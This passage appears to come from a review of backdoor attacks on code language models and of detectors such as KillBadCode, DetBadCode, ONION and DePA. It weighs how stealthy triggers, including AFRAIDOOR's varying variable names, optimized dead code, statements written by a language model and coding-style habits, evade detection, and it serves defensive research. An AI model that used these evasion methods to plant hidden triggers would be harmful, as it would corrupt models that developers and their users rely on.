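A pattern that occurs in one in 10,000 clean snippets carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of surprise. If the pattern is a single token, that token carries all of the surprise. A language model also has to predict where in the snippet the token will appear. With 100 equally likely positions, this adds about 6.6 bits, for a total of about 20.

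If the pattern is 30 tokens long, each token can be as predictable as in ordinary code, with only the combination being rare. The 13.3 bits then average 0.44 bits per token, or 0.66 if the position is included. This is well within normal variation, since the average cross-entropy of clean code can differ by more than one bit per token between projects or languages.

A single-token deletion test is unlikely to detect this. If deleting a typical token makes its neighbours 2 bits harder to predict, an extra 0.66 bits of surprise won't raise its deletion score above zero.

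Deleting the whole passage works a little better. In a 130-token function that otherwise averages 4 bits per token, removing the passage's 30 tokens, which carry 20 extra bits in total, lowers the mean by about 0.15 bits. But a passage that fits its context also helps the model predict the code after it, and if deleting the passage makes that code 15 bits harder to predict in total, the mean hardly changes.

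A 4-gram model's score may not reflect the rare combination at all, because the model covers at most four tokens at a time. Li and colleagues' trigger `ParseFunction` is a small example of the same problem. Both of its words are common in code, and ONION gave it a low score.

Repetition can still reveal the trigger. If the same 30-token passage appeared in 219 of Devign's 21,854 functions, it would stand out to a defender who expected it in one function per 10,000, or about two in total. Comparing the counts with those in a trusted collection of code would reveal the excess without the need to compute perplexity.

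KillBadCode can't use this clue directly, because repetition only matters for tokens that score above zero in at least some functions. Counting whole passages would avoid this problem, but it would also find licence checks, generated code and other harmless repetition, and would fail if the attacker varied the wording.

### How the detectors fared

Researchers have tested several detectors on triggers that are harder to spot. Most of these attacks were supplied by the same team that built the detector, which had little incentive to show its own method failing.

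| Trigger | Who designed it | Detector | Result | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp: words that fit their surroundings | The detector's team, adapting an attack on text | KillBadCode | Recall 96.48%, false positive rate 5.40% | None |
| BadCode-PPL: BadCode's tokens in natural-looking names | The detector's team | KillBadCode | Recall 94.93%, false positive rate 7.05% | None |
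| Statements written by a language model | CodeDetector's team | DetBadCode | Recall 94.22%, false positive rate 23.52% | 97.66%, probably before cleaning |
| Dead code optimized to avoid detection | The detector's team | DePA | F1 score 0.19, location accuracy 0.70 | None |
| AFRAIDOOR: variable names that differ in each program | Researchers studying attacks | ONION | 13% to 23% of the top-ranked words belonged to the trigger | 94% to 99% |

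The results for the two attacks on KillBadCode are averages over four tasks. DePA's location accuracy and ONION's share of trigger words measure how well each detector found the trigger itself, so they aren't comparable with recall over samples.

### More natural names against KillBadCode

Sun and colleagues used CodeBERT to make the triggers in both of their attacks more natural. Recall was 100% in the main tests and remained high with these triggers, at 100% for MixUp on clone detection and between 93.64% and 96.55% in the other seven tests.

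BadCode-PPL is a rather weak test because it keeps the same five tokens as BadCode's mixed version and changes only which token goes into which name. If all five are on KillBadCode's list of ten, their position doesn't matter, and recall is 100%. The lower recall suggests that at least one trigger dropped off the list. CodeBERT may have selected some of the tokens more often than others, so that one appeared too rarely to build up a large total.

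MixUp is harder to interpret because its trigger words depend on the context. Ten tokens could cover 96% of the poisoned samples only if a few words recurred in most of them, or if the trigger words often contained the same smaller tokens. Sun and colleagues don't list the words, so readers can't tell which happened.

CodeBERT was also a poor tool for choosing triggers to evade KillBadCode. The detector uses a 4-gram model, which scores `rb` as far more unusual than CodeBERT does, so an attacker who relies on CodeBERT may choose a name that the detector still scores as very unusual. Testing KillBadCode against triggers that a similar 4-gram model scores as natural would be much more informative.

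In code search, BadCode-PPL would have left about 143 poisoned samples in the training data, assuming the usual 1% poisoning. Without reported attack success rates, it is unclear whether those samples are enough for the backdoor to work, or whether the more natural triggers ever worked well.

Yuan and colleagues reprint the results and, in one passage, attribute them to DetBadCode. The figures are identical to those for KillBadCode, including the false positive rates, which DetBadCode's filters were designed to lower. They are almost certainly KillBadCode's results, so DetBadCode's performance on these two attacks is unknown. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of the poisoned samples escaped detection and that a stronger attacker could blend the trigger better into its context.

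### Statements written by a language model

Li and colleagues included a language-model-guided attack in CodePoisoner because fixed triggers ignore their context, so a human inspector might recognise them. This attack inserts statements that suit the surrounding program and differ between samples.

The KillBadCode experiments left this attack out because it requires someone to review the statements by hand. Yuan and colleagues later tested DetBadCode against it on the Devign defect-detection dataset and measured a recall of 94.22%, but a false positive rate of 23.52%. In Li and colleagues' own tests on different data, CodeDetector had found fewer than half of these poisoned samples but raised far fewer false alarms.

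Yuan and colleagues explain that the inserted statements contain more tokens that fit the context. So DetBadCode can't flag these statements without also flagging a lot of ordinary code. At 1% poisoning, it would discard about 5,090 clean functions to remove 206 of the 219 poisoned ones, a precision of about 4%. It still does better than chance, since flagging functions at random at the same rate would catch only about 52 poisoned ones.

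Yuan and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 97.66%, but it's unclear whether they measured it before or after cleaning. The caption refers to CodeBERT after fine-tuning on the attack dataset, which suggests the data hadn't been cleaned, and this is also the more plausible reading. If the figure describes the cleaned data, around 13 surviving samples were enough to keep the backdoor almost fully effective, and the defence failed despite its high recall. If it describes the poisoned data, they don't report the success rate after cleaning. Either way, the test doesn't support their claim that it proves DetBadCode is stable against inserted triggers.

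It is unclear what the backdoored model learns when every inserted statement is different. The statements may share patterns typical of the language model that wrote them, such as certain names or checks. If so, clean code from the same language model could activate the backdoor by accident. The trigger would then become less useful to an attacker as machine-written code becomes more common, which is another form of the same trade-off.

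### Dead code optimized against DePA

Tsai and colleagues tested DePA against dead code optimized to stay below its threshold. They optimized the code with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best ones. The search used 100 candidates and ran for 20 rounds on MBPP, with 5% of programs poisoned. DePA's F1 score for finding poisoned programs stopped falling after ten rounds.

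The final F1 score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 for the four ordinary triggers on the same dataset. If DePA's false positive rate on MBPP was at most 15%, as its other results imply, it caught no more than about two fifths of the poisoned programs.

DePA still located the planted code fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.70. This was lower than its accuracy of at least 0.90 for each of the ordinary triggers on MBPP, but far above ONION's 0.26 and 0.22. A condition that is never true seems to remain a little odd even after optimization.

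The search was fairly small and covered only one family of dead code, and Tsai and colleagues say it may not have found the worst case. An attacker who could use other kinds of statements might find triggers that are harder to detect. But the search optimized only for evading detection, and without an attack success rate, it is unclear whether a model would learn the resulting triggers.

### Names that change from program to program

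*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* provides the best evidence against a strict trade-off. Its attack, AFRAIDOOR, renames local variables differently in each program, so no fixed token marks the poisoned samples.

AFRAIDOOR selects names that already push a separate model towards the attacker's output. The trade-off argument assumes that a trigger means nothing until training links it to the target, so the trigger has to be rare for the link to form. But AFRAIDOOR's names may already favour the target, and training can strengthen that association.

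Yang, Xu and their colleagues tested AFRAIDOOR on describing Python functions in English and predicting method names. They poisoned 5% of the data and trained three models. AFRAIDOOR's triggers were much less conspicuous than fixed or grammar-generated dead code, but without any defence the attack still succeeded between 94% and 99% of the time, compared with 100% for both kinds of dead code.

To test ONION, they ranked the words in each poisoned program by deletion score. If a trigger had M words, they took the top M and measured how many belonged to the trigger:

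| Task and scoring model | AFRAIDOOR | Grammar-generated dead code | Fixed dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code description, CodeGPT | 13.22% | 21.33% | 41.58% |
| Code description, CodeBERT | 21.56% | 22.74% | 29.42% |
| Code description, model trained on poisoned data | 19.22% | 27.12% | 29.50% |
| Method names, CodeGPT | 13.22% | 21.33% | 15.75% |
| Method names, CodeBERT | 15.64% | 18.48% | 16.33% |
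| Method names, model trained on poisoned data | 22.53% | 32.45% | 36.25% |

AFRAIDOOR's triggers were the hardest to find in every row, but sometimes by less than one percentage point. ONION also did poorly on the fixed dead-code statement. That statement has about a dozen tokens, and the average function has 124, so picking tokens at random would score around 9%.

Some of the numbers may be wrong. With CodeGPT, the results for AFRAIDOOR and for the grammar-generated code don't change between the two tasks, while the result for the fixed code changes a lot, which looks like a copying error. The paper's introduction also reports a much larger gap for ONION, with ONION detecting 2.55% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers and about 90% of the others. Those figures nearly match the paper's results for spectral signatures, so they probably don't belong to ONION.

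The attacks differed more clearly in a second experiment, in which the researchers deleted the words that ONION ranked highest and checked whether the backdoor still worked. Deleting one word stopped the fixed trigger almost every time, so the top-ranked word must nearly always have been part of it. For the grammar-generated triggers, deleting one word stopped only 3.33% of attacks on code description, but deleting five stopped more than 95%. The defence worked much less often against AFRAIDOOR, and deleting five words helped little more than deleting one.

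This is probably because AFRAIDOOR spreads its trigger over several variables. If ONION removes one name, the others can still activate the backdoor. Deletion also can't restore the original name.

People had trouble with these triggers as well. Three software engineers each looked for poisoned samples in three sets of 375 programs, one for each attack. They found all of the fixed triggers, 89% of the grammar-generated ones and only 4% of AFRAIDOOR's. They also spent longer on AFRAIDOOR, an average of 126 minutes, and nearly everything they flagged was clean. One participant said he ended up marking messy code because he couldn't find a pattern.

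The same participant had found the fixed trigger by noticing an exception statement he had already seen in other programs. He then used his editor's search function to find the other copies. In effect, he pooled evidence across samples as KillBadCode does, but without judging how surprising the statement was. Another participant tried searching for the grammar-generated triggers but had to reread the code because the triggers' wording varied.

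Testing KillBadCode on AFRAIDOOR would be useful, since nobody seems to have published such a result. With 15,000 poisoned samples, some replacement names probably recur hundreds of times, which could give them large totals. But if the attack uses many different names, a list of ten tokens will miss most of the samples.

### Coding style, refactoring and comments

A trigger could be a combination of ordinary coding habits, such as using `while` where most programmers would use `for`, or writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i += 1`. It doesn't have to add or rename anything. Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, could leave a similar pattern throughout a program. Yuan and colleagues don't test either kind of trigger, but they concede that DetBadCode may be less effective against both and describe them as an open challenge.

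Deleting tokens doesn't help in these cases. Removing `while` from a working loop makes the code invalid, so perplexity will usually rise. Deleting the whole line removes part of what the program does. DetBadCode's program analysis would make this worse, because it keeps a function if none of the suspicious tokens can be removed safely.

The trade-off still applies to the whole pattern. Suppose a function shows five habits, each shared by one in five programmers. If the habits were independent, all five would occur together in about one function out of 3,125, which is rare enough for a strong link. The combination carries 11.6 bits, but spread over five ordinary choices of 2.3 bits each, possibly many lines apart. In practice, habits tend to occur together because the same person or tool wrote the code, so the combination would be more common and the link weaker.

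A defender could look for coding habits linked to the target label instead of surprising tokens. A combination of habits that appears almost entirely under one label is suspicious even when every token is natural. DetBadCode's label filter uses this idea, but only for single tokens that KillBadCode has already listed. Extending it to combinations would require checking an enormous number of them, and some would favour one label by chance.

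Rewriting all the training code in a standard style might work better. An automatic formatter removes differences in spacing and layout, and a more thorough tool could convert equivalent loops and assignments to the same form. This could remove some triggers without detecting them. But it would also remove variety that a code generator might need to learn, and it would not remove a trigger in the program's overall organisation.

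Triggers in comments are a simpler gap. KillBadCode and DetBadCode examine only code, so they miss these triggers however strange the wording. Both papers acknowledge this and suggest combining the detectors with natural language processing methods. ONION is an obvious candidate because it was designed for English, and a meaningless word in an otherwise normal comment is close to the kind of trigger it handles best. But legitimate comments also contain ticket numbers, web addresses and colleagues' names, so false alarms would be common. Deleting all comments before training is safer for a defect detector, which can usually do without them. It would harm a code generator much more, because code generators often learn from comments what the code is supposed to do.
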